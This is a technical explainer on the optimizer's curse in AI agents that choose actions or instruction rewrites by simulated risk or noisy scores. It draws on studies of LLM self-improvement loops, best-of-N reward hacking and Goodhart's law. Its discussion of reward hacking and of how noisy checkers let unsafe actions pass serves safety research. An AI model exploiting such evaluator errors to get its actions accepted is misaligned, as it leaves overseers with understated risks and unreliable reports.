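Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft tested this arithmetic in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, published in October 2026. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. Because the models select instructions for high value rather than actions for low risk, the curse makes the selected version's score too high. The study didn't cover agents acting in an environment.

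The main experiments used small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer needed (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote K = 4 new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on a selection set of n items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. In some runs the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, which gave a close estimate of its true value.

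These runs let Hu and Tang check the weight w. They split the 600 items into a small set for picking the best of each round's candidates and a remainder for measuring how good the pick really was. They then took the winner's advantage over the round's average on the remainder and divided it by the same advantage on the small set. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, and for selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the model of selection predicted this ratio with a mean absolute error of 0.034 when it used the actual distribution of the candidates' effects. The error rose to 0.064 with a normal distribution, and the formula overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were disastrous. With 16 items in the selection set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage was real.

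The predictions agree well with the observations, but both drew on the same held-out data. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the arithmetic has the right form than that anyone could forecast the ratio. When the researchers estimated the weight using only information that would have been available to a loop at that point, the error rose to 0.10. Shrinking the winners' advantages by that estimate still brought their average to within 0.6 points of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage at 16 items.

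The four rewrites in a round also shared part of their error, because the program compared them all with the same current instruction on the same items. Only about 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to a candidate. In their pilot study, Hu and Tang mistakenly treated all of the variance as specific, and they report that they therefore subtracted too much noise from the spread between candidates.

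The main study ran the loops for 20 rounds, with hypotheses written down before the first run. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using sixteen times as many items cuts the sampling noise to a quarter, so the formula for a single choice predicts that the gap shrinks by a factor between 4 (if noise dominates) and 16 (if the true spread dominates). The observed factors ranged from 4 to 13. This is only a rough check, because the loops used the same items in every round and their errors could build up in ways the formula leaves out.

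Another experiment comes close to the trade between candidates and rollouts. GEPA is a program that searches for better instructions and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set. The researchers gave it a budget of 2,250 evaluations and varied the size of that set, so a smaller set left room for more candidates. On TREC, with a newer Qwen model, the average gains in percentage points were:

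| Validation items | Candidates found | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

As in the calculated budget table, the real result hardly moved while the reported one changed greatly. The formula got the direction right but predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points for the 16-item search, compared with an actual overstatement of 26.5. GEPA's candidates aren't independent draws from a pool, because the program uses the same validation scores to select which candidates to develop further. Hu and Tang also directly tested different ways to split 256 evaluations per round between K and n in their own loops, but many splits had only two or three runs, and the differences were too small to identify a best one.

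A fresh evaluation corrected the reported gains better than any formula did. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias. For loops with 16 selection items, it reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as the average real gain.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final instructions. One rule used a prior from a pilot study to calculate posterior means and adopted a rewrite only if its posterior mean and measured gain were both positive. With 16 items, its runs ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance. Another rule picked the best rewrite on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Its runs ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. Neither pooled difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish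 that these rules are worse.

The posterior-mean rule had looked better on single decisions with fresh items, where it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision at n = 16. Most of that advantage came from changing the instruction less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The rewrites it adopted made things worse 59% of the time, compared with 58% for greedy acceptance.

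## What does it mean when the chosen action showed no harm in any simulation?

Serious harms are rare, so an agent that estimates risk by counting harmful rollouts will often have a candidate action with no harmful rollouts. It then picks that action and reports a risk of zero, even if the true risk is several percent. The formulas for normally distributed errors fit this case badly, because a count can't go below zero.

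### Ten commands, 20 rollouts each

Suppose an agent has ten commands to choose from, each with a true risk of 5%, and simulates each one 20 times. A given command has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of showing no harm in all 20 simulations. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 98.8%. The agent therefore almost always reports zero risk for the command it chooses, even though the true risk is 5%.

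One command can give these results:

| Harmful rollouts out of 20 | Estimated risk | How often | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% | −5 |
| 1 | 5% | 38% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | +5 |
| 3 | 15% | 6% | +10 |
| 4 or more | 20% or more | 2% | +15 or more |

The estimates still average 5%, so they are unbiased, but the errors are lopsided. Estimates are often 5 points too low, the largest underestimate possible, while overestimates are rarer but can reach 10 points or more.

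The noise here is 4.9 points, so the normal formula puts the lowest of ten estimates 7.5 points below the true risk, at −2.5%. But an estimate can't be negative, and the lowest one averages about 0.06%. That is a smaller understatement than the formula gives, but it still leaves out nearly all of the true risk. On average, 3.6 of the ten commands show no harm, so the agent needs some other reason to choose among them.

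The usual error bar also fails. The standard error for a share p of harmful rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero. An agent that used this as its σ in the Bayesian correction would treat its estimate as noiseless and leave it at zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the common approximate methods don't work when a study records no adverse events. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that methods of this kind usually give error bars far too small when a test of a language model has fewer than a few hundred questions.

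With 100 rollouts per command, the chance that at least one of the ten shows no harm falls to 6%. But 100 rollouts will still often miss rarer harms. For example, they will miss the harm from a command that does damage once in 1,000 runs 90% of the time.

### When some commands really are safer

In that example, the agent had nothing to gain from choosing. Now suppose that half of the possible commands have a true risk of 1% and the other half 10%. A 1% command shows no harm in 20 rollouts 82% of the time, and a 10% command does so 12% of the time. So 87% of the commands with a clean record are of the safer kind, and the average true risk among them is

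0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 10% = 2.2%.

A command picked at random from this pool would have a 5.5% risk of causing harm, so using the simulation to choose has cut the risk by more than half. The reported zero is still misleading, mostly because in 13% of cases the agent is about to run a command with a 10% risk.

The 2.2% depends on how many commands in the pool are of the safer kind. If only one in ten were, the average true risk after 20 clean rollouts would be 6.2%, and if nine in ten were, it would be 1.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows the same dependence in a medical example. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. If doctors initially expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95%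 sure that its risk was below 0.75%, their estimate after those 167 patients should be 0.022%. Choosing a prior intended to express no opinion doesn't remove the dependence, because different priors of this kind give 95% upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

Adding more commands soon stops helping. With ten commands from the half-and-half pool, at least one shows no harm in any simulation 99.8% of the time, so further commands mostly add to the number tied. If the agent breaks ties at random, the average true risk of a chosen command with no simulated harm is 2.2%, whether there are ten commands or a thousand. Simulating the tied commands again would help more. With ten commands, another 20 rollouts for each tied command, about 94 in total on average, would lower the average true risk of those that still show no harm to 1.2%.

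This result depends on breaking ties at random. An agent trying to free disk space might instead choose the tied command that frees the most, which could well be one of the riskier ones. If it ran a command with a 10% true risk whenever one was tied for lowest simulated risk, the average true risk with ten candidates would be 5.2%, almost the same as picking a candidate at random.

### How high could the true risk be?

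Without a prior, we can still work out how high the true risk would have to be before 20 clean rollouts became surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact figure for small medical trials. If the true risk is π, all n rollouts end without harm with probability (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to α = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of

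π = 1 − α^(1/n),

which is 13.9% for n = 20. Any riskier command would show a clean record less than 5% of the time. A common shortcut is the "rule of three", 3/n, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They restrict it to n above 30. At n = 50 it gives 6%, and the exact bound is 5.8%.

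The 13.9% bound is valid only for a command chosen before the simulations are run. Suppose ten commands each have a true risk of 14%. Any one of them shows no harm in any simulation about 4.9% of the time, and the bound is then wrong, which is within the 5% error rate of a 95% bound. But at least one of the ten shows no harm 39% of the time, and the agent picks that one. If the agent applied the 13.9% bound to its pick, it would be wrong in 39% of its decisions while claiming 95% confidence.

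The bound remains valid after the agent picks a command if it holds for all ten commands at once. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide α by the number of candidates, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each of the ten bounds then fails at most 0.5% of the time, so there is at most a 5% chance that any of them fails, including the one for the command the agent picks. For 20 clean rollouts, the bound rises to 1 − 0.005^(1/20), or 23.3%.

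This protection requires only slightly more rollouts as candidates are added, since for small risks the bound is about (3 + ln K)/n. A command fixed in advance needs 99 clean rollouts to support a claim that its risk is below the administrator's 3% limit. The winner among ten candidates needs 174, and the winner among a hundred needs 250.

Simulating the chosen action again removes the selection bias from its estimate. It also makes the smaller bound valid, often with fewer rollouts than it would take to bound every action at once. If the agent simulates ten commands 20 times each, picks one, and finds no harm in 20 new rollouts of it, the 13.9% bound holds after 220 rollouts in total. Getting the same bound for all ten commands at once would take 36 rollouts each, or 360 in total.

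In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a different problem: when to trust an answer to a maths question because a proof checker had verified a formal version of it. They had 125 possible rules for accepting answers and wanted 95% confidence that at most 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they chose and certified the rule on the same data, correcting for all 125 rules left each with an α of only 0.0004, and none qualified in any of 20 random divisions of the data. When they chose the rule on one part of the data and certified it on another, it qualified in 12 of the 20. The divisions reused the same 500 problems, so these are not 20 independent trials, but the correction clearly made it harder to certify a rule.

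All of these bounds apply to the rate of harm the simulator would show over unlimited runs. If the simulator cannot represent a hazard, no run will show harm from it.

### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound can also do harm when it is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, following about 13,000 correct negatives. A false-positive rate of zero would have implied that she certainly had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three upper limit for that rate gave a probability of about 2%, while using the posterior mean, which drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5%. The upper limit looks cautious, but here it understated the chance that she was ill.

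Bounds are also awkward for comparing options. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when n trials produce no events, and as the share of trials with an event otherwise. The choice of estimate matters when an agent has simulated some commands more than others. Judged by shares alone, a command with no harm in 5 rollouts (0%) looks safer than one with a single harmful rollout in 100 (1%). With the suggested formula, the first command's estimate is 8%, so the second looks safer.

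However, the formula doesn't correct for choosing the command with the lowest simulated risk. If ten commands each had a true risk of 5%, it would nearly always give an estimate of 2% for the chosen one.

### Proposing until something passes

An agent may also propose one command at a time and run the first that passes a test. If each unsafe proposal passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m unsafe proposals passes is

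1 − (1 − q)^m.

With q = 5% and m = 20, this probability is 64%. A test that catches 95% of unsafe commands will probably miss at least one if the agent submits 20 of them.

If an agent can keep proposing commands without limit, one will eventually pass. Suppose a command passes if it causes no harm in 20 simulated rollouts, and every command the agent proposes has a true risk of 10%. The agent will then run one after about eight proposals on average, and its log will show a command with no simulated harm.

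For q = 1/4 and m = 3, the formula gives 37/64, or 58%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) uses this figure for the chance that a noisy checker accepts an invalid candidate when it checks the candidate three times and one pass is enough. If the candidate must pass at least two of the three checks, the chance drops to 5/32, or 16%. Errors still accumulate over new proposals, however. After ten unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one has passed under this stricter rule is 82%.

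More attempts don't automatically make the accepted command riskier. In the half-and-half pool, 13% of the commands with a clean record are 10% commands, whether they were proposed first or tenth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make a similar point about language models that rewrite code until it passes a set of tests. Resampling can't lower the probability that a wrong solution passes, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is available. When they penalized wrong solutions that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

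In practice, though, an agent doesn't know which pool it is drawing from, and a long run of failed proposals makes a risky pool more likely. Suppose half of its tasks offer the half-and-half pool, and in the other half every possible command has a 10% risk. If the first proposal passes, its average true risk is 3.8%. If nine proposals fail and the tenth passes, the average is 9.7%, because 96% of these cases come from tasks with no safer command. Both commands come with the same 20 clean rollouts, so the administrator can't tell them apart without seeing how many proposals failed.

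An agent can allow for this by making the test harder for each new proposal. Lu points out that rejected proposals also use up part of the permitted error, and gives a schedule in which the first proposal gets half of the total, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. For a 3% risk limit and a total permitted error of 5%, the first proposal would need 122 clean rollouts and each later one about 23 more than the last. Many acceptable proposals would fail, however. One with a true risk of 1% would pass the first test only 29% of the time, although one with a risk of 0.1% would pass 89% of the time.

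The schedule also relies on fresh tests. If the agent faces the same hidden test each time, it can learn from its failures what to try next. In Lu's example, the test is one task drawn at random from N, and each of N candidates can do a different task. Any single candidate has a 1 in N chance of passing, but an agent that tries them all on the same test is certain to find one that passes.

### The retry loop in WAC

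*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes WAC, a web agent with a retry loop of this kind that feeds the judge's reasons into the next proposals. The world model makes only one prediction per candidate action, and the judge scores it 0 if the action would fail, 0.5 if it would partly complete the task and 1 if it would fully complete it. The threshold is 0.4, so partial completion can be enough. WAC allows at most three rounds of refinement and carries the three best actions from each round into the next. If no action has reached the threshold by the end, WAC executes the one with the highest score.

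The cap limits how many chances a bad action gets, but the last step means that WAC always acts. Shen and colleagues criticise earlier agents for having to commit to an action even when no candidate is suitable, but their own agent does the same after the final round. An agent meant to avoid harm would do better to stop there and ask a person.

In the published pseudocode, the retained actions also go through the simulator and the judge again in every round, which resembles Lu's example of the repeated check. If the results were independent, a retained action with a 1 in 4 chance of passing each time would have a 37/64 chance of passing at least once in three rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because the same models make the predictions and judgements each time and are likely to produce the same results.

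WAC's score measures progress on the task, so a harmful side effect lowers it only if the judge predicts that it would set the task back. WAC also runs only one rollout per action, which gives very little evidence about rare harms. After one clean rollout, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk is 95%.

The feedback may still lead to better proposals, and an action that has really improved deserves to pass. The evidence for this is thin so far. WAC completed 24.5% of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, compared with 22.7% for WebDreamer, which has no retry loop. The difference is about four tasks, and WAC also had help from the world model in proposing actions. On a subset of 56 tasks, adding only the retry loop to WebDreamer raised its success rate from 32.1% to 33.9%, or one more task. Shen and colleagues measured how often the agents finished their tasks, so we can't tell from the results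 how often an action that passed the judge went on to do damage.

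## Which simulator errors make a wider search raise the true risk?

Adding candidates from the same pool tends to lower the winning estimate. This lowers the true risk of the chosen action only if lower estimates still mean safer actions, on average, among the lowest estimates. They do when the simulator's errors are independent and normal with equal variance. Candidates with an estimate of R̂ then have an average true risk of m + w(R̂ − m), which falls as R̂ falls. A wider search starts to raise the true risk when the simulator's errors reverse this relationship among the lowest estimates.

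How far a wider search can raise the true risk depends on whether the simulator's errors are related to that risk. If every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, whatever its true risk, a safer candidate is at least as likely as a riskier one to get the lowest estimate. The chosen action is then, on average, no riskier than one picked at random, even if some errors are enormous. A search can do worse than a random choice only if the errors make riskier actions more likely to get the lowest estimate.

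### Unequal noise

A simulator is usually more accurate for actions that resemble its training data. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent can choose between familiar commands, each with a true risk of 20%, and unfamiliar ones, each with a true risk of 23%. The simulator's risk estimates are unbiased, with noise of 1 percentage point for familiar commands and 6 points for unfamiliar ones.

With one command of each kind, the unfamiliar estimate minus the familiar one averages 3 points and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 6²) = 6.08. The unfamiliar command wins if this difference is negative. Zero lies 3/6.08 = 0.49 standard deviations below the average, so this happens 31% of the time. The average true risk of the chosen command is

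20% + 0.31 × 3 = 20.9%.

With ten commands of each kind, κ_10 = 1.54, so the lowest estimate averages 20 − 1.54 = 18.5% for the familiar commands and 23 − 6 × 1.54 = 13.8% for the unfamiliar ones. The agent picks a familiar command only if all ten unfamiliar estimates are above the lowest familiar one. Each unfamiliar estimate has about a 77.5% chance of being above 18.5%, so the chance that all ten are is 0.775^10, or about 8%. The lowest familiar estimate varies a little between decisions, but this barely changes the result. The agent therefore picks an unfamiliar command about 92% of the time, and the average true risk is 20% + 0.92 × 3 = 22.8%.

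| Commands of each kind | Unfamiliar command wins | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 18.8% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 75% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 92% | 13.7% | 22.8% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 23.0% |

Picking at random would give an average true risk of 21.5%. Picking the command with the lowest estimate is safer than that when the pool has one or two commands of each kind, but riskier when it has three or more. In a pool with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar commands, a command with an estimate of 20% is probably familiar, so its average true risk is 20.4%. A command with an estimate of 17% is probably unfamiliar, so its average true risk is higher, at 22.7%.

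If the unfamiliar commands also differed in true risk, a very wide search would find some with low risk. If their true risks had a spread of 2 points, the agent would need more than half a million unfamiliar candidates before its choice was, on average, as safe as a familiar command.

The same thing can happen when an agent compares new alternatives with a default it has used many times. Suppose the default has a known risk of 20%, every alternative has a true risk of 22%, and the noise in the alternatives' estimates is 2 points. The agent switches only if an alternative's estimate is below 20%, so every switch looks like an improvement. A single alternative gives such an estimate 16% of the time, but at least one of ten does so 82% of the time. Going from one alternative to ten therefore raises the average true risk from 20.3% to 21.6%.

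*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* proves a version of this for language models that rewrite their own instructions. If every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses fresh test items, writing more versions per round makes the program more likely to adopt one. Assuming that every rewrite is harmful is pessimistic but not far-fetched, since only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round in the study's runs improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

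Noise also tends to be unequal when an agent estimates the risk of new behavior from records of old behavior. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has a safe policy and wants a better one. The agent can estimate a new policy's risk by giving more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. The paper points out that adopting the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favors estimates that understate the risk. The more a policy differs from the safe one, the more its estimate depends on a few heavily weighted records, so the most aggressive policies tend to have the noisiest estimates.

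### Omitted hazards

One of the agent's candidate actions might be to move old files to a shared network drive that another team wipes every night. The simulator covers only the server, so it leaves out the wipe and the files survive every rollout. The estimated risk is 0% whether the agent runs 50 rollouts or 50,000.

Suppose 2% of candidate actions carry a harm that the simulator can't represent. If that harm is independent of the risks the simulator does represent, the chosen action carries it 2% of the time, whether there are 5 candidates or 500. A larger pool is more likely to contain at least one such action (the probability is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, for 50 candidates), but the agent is no more likely to choose one. A wider search still reduces the other risks.

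The network drive is worse because a hidden harm replaces a visible one. The simulator counts deleting files as a risk, but moving them somewhere it doesn't cover removes that risk from the estimate. The earlier pool had an average true risk of 20%, a true spread of 3 points and noise of 3 points. If 2% of its candidates are replaced with actions that have an estimated risk of zero and a true risk of 30%, the agent chooses one of them whenever it considers any.

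| Candidates | Chance of at least one hidden hazard | Average true risk of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 19.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 24.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 28.0% |

Five candidates is the best number here. Beyond that, the growing chance of including a hidden hazard outweighs the benefit of having more ordinary actions to choose from.

More rollouts can make an agent more likely to choose a command whose hazard the simulator cannot represent. Suppose nine commands each have a true risk of 1%, and a tenth command has such a hazard and never shows harm in simulation. After 20 rollouts each, most of the nine also show no harm, so an agent that breaks ties at random picks the hazardous command only 12% of the time. After 500 rollouts each, nearly all of the nine have shown some harm, and the agent picks the hazardous command 97% of the time. Simulating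 tied commands again helps when the simulator can represent every harm, but here it eliminates the safer commands from the tie.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones. Whether the tails are heavy or light determines how much of an extreme estimate comes from the true risk and how much from simulator error.

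Suppose the true risks are normally distributed, and a candidate looks 6 standard deviations safer than average. If the simulator's errors are also normal with the same standard deviation, the candidate is about 8,000 times as likely to be 3 standard deviations safer, with error adding the other 3, as to be average with an error of 6. This is because two moderately unusual values are far more likely than one very unusual value when both distributions are normal. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, on the same scale), an average candidate with an error of 6 is more than eight times as likely as the even split. For a candidate that looks 10 standard deviations safer, an average true risk with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as an even split.

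In a crude version, the simulator crashes for one candidate in 100 and records zero risk, however dangerous the action is. In the same pool as before, without the hidden hazards, the chosen action's average true risk is 17.0% with 10 candidates and 16.8% with 20, then rises to 18.1% with 100 and 20.0% with 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, the chosen action is almost always one whose simulation crashed, so the agent is in effect choosing at random. The risk goes no higher because crashes are equally likely for safe and risky actions.

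The formal result comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their paper is mainly about training language models with a penalty for straying from the original model, but it also covers selection. They write an option's score as V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error, and keep only options with a score of at least t. For an agent choosing by risk, V would be how much safer an action is than average. They prove that as t rises, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options if:

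- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, which means that a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one large error;
- the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

They call this outcome catastrophic because the selection achieves nothing. But for errors with tails lighter than any exponential, such as normal errors, they prove that the average true value of the selected options grows without limit if V and X are independent and V has no upper limit. Risk can't fall below zero, so the equivalent for an agent would be that the true risk keeps approaching the lowest in the pool.

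*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the score as the sum of goal and error, and gives a more specific result for power laws. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An agent that had already reached those scores would do better to choose a slightly lower one.

The assumption that errors are independent of true values matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every error is either normal or zero and every estimate is unbiased. The true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options are scored exactly. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to the noisy middle group, so selection can't find the exceptional options.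 Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches zero as the score rises. The limit should be one standard deviation above the average, because options at the upper edge of the noisy group need the least luck to get a very high score, but their conclusion that the true value stops growing still holds.

It isn't clear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. When the researchers used an optimization program to search for texts with extreme scores, the highest scores were only modestly above the usual range. These results suggest that the two models' scores are light-tailed,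 but that is only indirect evidence that their errors are too, and neither model simulates actions.

The error in an estimated probability of harm can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can't exceed 100 percentage points. Harm measured in money or lost files has no such limit. Capping the estimates would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to consider huge losses.

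A simulator can understate an action's harm by at most the true amount, though it can overstate even a safe command's harm by any amount. Only very harmful actions can therefore have their harm greatly understated, so the errors aren't independent of the true harm. The chosen action's true risk can then rise above the pool's average, as it does with the network drive.

### The types of Goodhart's law

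Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Each example in the table involves either the disk-cleaning agent or a web-browsing agent.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a good score also selects for lucky errors | The log deletion has an estimate of 2% and a true risk of 5% |
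| Extremal | Selection leads to cases where the usual relation between score and goal breaks down | The files move to a drive outside the simulated server |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes how the score relates to the goal | The agent deletes the access records that the simulator uses to tell which files people need |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | A website's owner designs a harmful button so that it looks safe in simulation |

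The plain optimizer's curse is the regressional type. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they say no choice of measure can avoid the curse, because every inexact measure has some noise to select for.

The commands with unequal noise are also a regressional case, since every estimate is unbiased. The case becomes extremal if the simulator is systematically wrong about unfamiliar commands. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Tests in ordinary weather would not reveal this error. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal also fit the regressional description, although they behave very differently from the normal noise in the model.

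Omitted hazards correspond to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on something the measure leaves out. In their classification, a missing factor that is distributed like the expected noise only makes the regressional problem worse, while one with a different distribution causes an extremal problem. A harm that is absent from 98% of actions and severe in the rest falls in the second group.

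The type determines which corrections work. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional type seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The paper compares the extremal type to extrapolating beyond the data, and warns that the change can be sharp and hard to anticipate. In the pool with hidden hazards, w is 0.5 for ordinary candidates, so the Bayesian formula raises the hazardous action's estimate from 0% to 10%, but its true risk is 30%. The agent would still choose that action, because the formula moves every estimate towards the average by the same proportion and so can't change their order.

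### When does true quality peak?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that as N increased, the true quality of a language model's best-scoring answer first improved and then declined. Two papers from 2025 prove when this can happen in best-of-N selection.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a scorer by its root-mean-square error ε, averaged over the answers that a language model typically proposes. They compare the chosen answer with what some good policy would produce. Once N is large enough, the shortfall in true quality is at most a constant times

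R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √N·ε.

R is the largest possible true score. C is the coverage, which measures how much more often the good policy gives its answers than the model proposes them. C is high if good answers are rare among the proposals. The term with C shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of proposals is more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows with N because the scorer has more chances to make a large error.

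The √N arises because an answer can win only if the model proposes it, and the chance that it appears among N proposals is at most N times the chance that it appears in one. The winner's average squared error is therefore at most Nε², so its average error is at most √N·ε.

For a simulator with a root-mean-square error of 2 percentage points, this limits the average understatement to 6.3 points with 10 candidates and 20 points with 100. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 points for every candidate gives only 3.1 and 5.0 points. The limit is higher because it allows for errors concentrated in a few candidates. If a simulator is right about 99% of candidates and understates the risk of the other 1% by 20 points, its root-mean-square error is also 2 points. A pool of 100 contains at least one of these understated candidates 63% of the time. Two simulators can therefore have the same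 root-mean-square error in a test but differ greatly in how safe they are to search with.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N grows with N. For any sufficiently large N, there is a problem in which best-of-N falls short by about √N·ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the model proposes good answers fairly often. This is a worst case for each N, so it doesn't mean that quality declines in every problem. In the worst case, even the ideal N leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would achieve order ε. With an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, leaving constants aside. The selection method that Huang and colleagues propose achieves order ε, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases.

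In their experiments, the effect of selection depended a lot on the scorer. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered questions from three sets of maths and science problems, and one of four reward models picked the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. In 10 of the 12 combinations of problem set and reward model, accuracy was higher than without selection, by as much as 42%. Both exceptions involved the smallest reward model. On school maths problems, using its selections reduced accuracy by 5.6%. Even where selection helped, choosing from fewer answers might have helped more.

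*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how true quality changes with an answer's rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The rank of the highest-scoring of N answers has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. With 50 candidates, the highest-scoring one is in the top 5% of all possible scores 92% of the time. A test on 100 typical actions would include only about five from that range.

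For very large N, the true quality of the chosen option therefore depends only on the options at the very top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the slopes of true quality against score at the two ends of the ranking determine how the chosen option's true quality changes with N. If true quality rises with the score at the bottom of the ranking and falls with it at the top, the chosen option gets better and then worse as N increases. If true quality rises with the score at both ends, adding candidates always improves the chosen option.

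Suppose an agent's possible actions are either safe or harmful. When they are ranked by simulated safety, the bottom 50% are harmful, the next 40% are safe, and the top 10% are harmful because of a hazard that the simulator omits. If the agent samples N actions at random and picks the one that ranks highest, the chance that its pick is safe is 0.9^N − 0.5^N. That chance is 40% for one candidate, peaks at 60% for three, and drops to 4% for 30.

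The paper's theorem that there is at most one such turning point for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose the top 0.1% of the ranking in the example is safe after all. The chance of a safe choice then peaks at 61% with three candidates, falls to 5% with 45, and rises again to 63% with 1,000. A single peak is certain only if true quality goes up and then down along the ranking, without rising again. If an agent's results get worse as it adds candidates, it therefore can't be sure that they would keep getting worse, though few agents could search widely enough to find out.

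The same paper gives a program, HedgeTune, that calculates the best N from a sample of options whose scores and true quality are both known. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and true quality only among the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer did about 10% better than always picking the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports robot simulations in which simulator errors made results on some tasks worse as N increased.

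Finding the peak this way requires true outcomes for the top-ranked options. These are easy to get for answers to maths problems. For an agent's riskiest mistakes, someone would have to run the actions that look safest in simulation, in a setting where the harm doesn't matter, and count how often they go wrong.

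## What happens when the choice is repeated at every step of a plan?

Freeing 40 gigabytes may take several commands. If the agent considers four commands at each of five steps, it can form 4⁵ = 1,024 different plans. In general, b actions per step over d steps give b^d plans. An agent that simulates all of them and follows the one with the lowest total risk has far more chances of finding an estimate that is too low than an agent choosing a single command.

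### How far off is the safest-looking plan?

Suppose that all plans have the same true risk and that a plan's risk is the sum of its steps' risks. This sum is exact if risk means expected harm, and nearly exact if it means a small probability of harm. Suppose also that each step's simulated risk has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and that plans that begin with the same steps share the errors for those steps.

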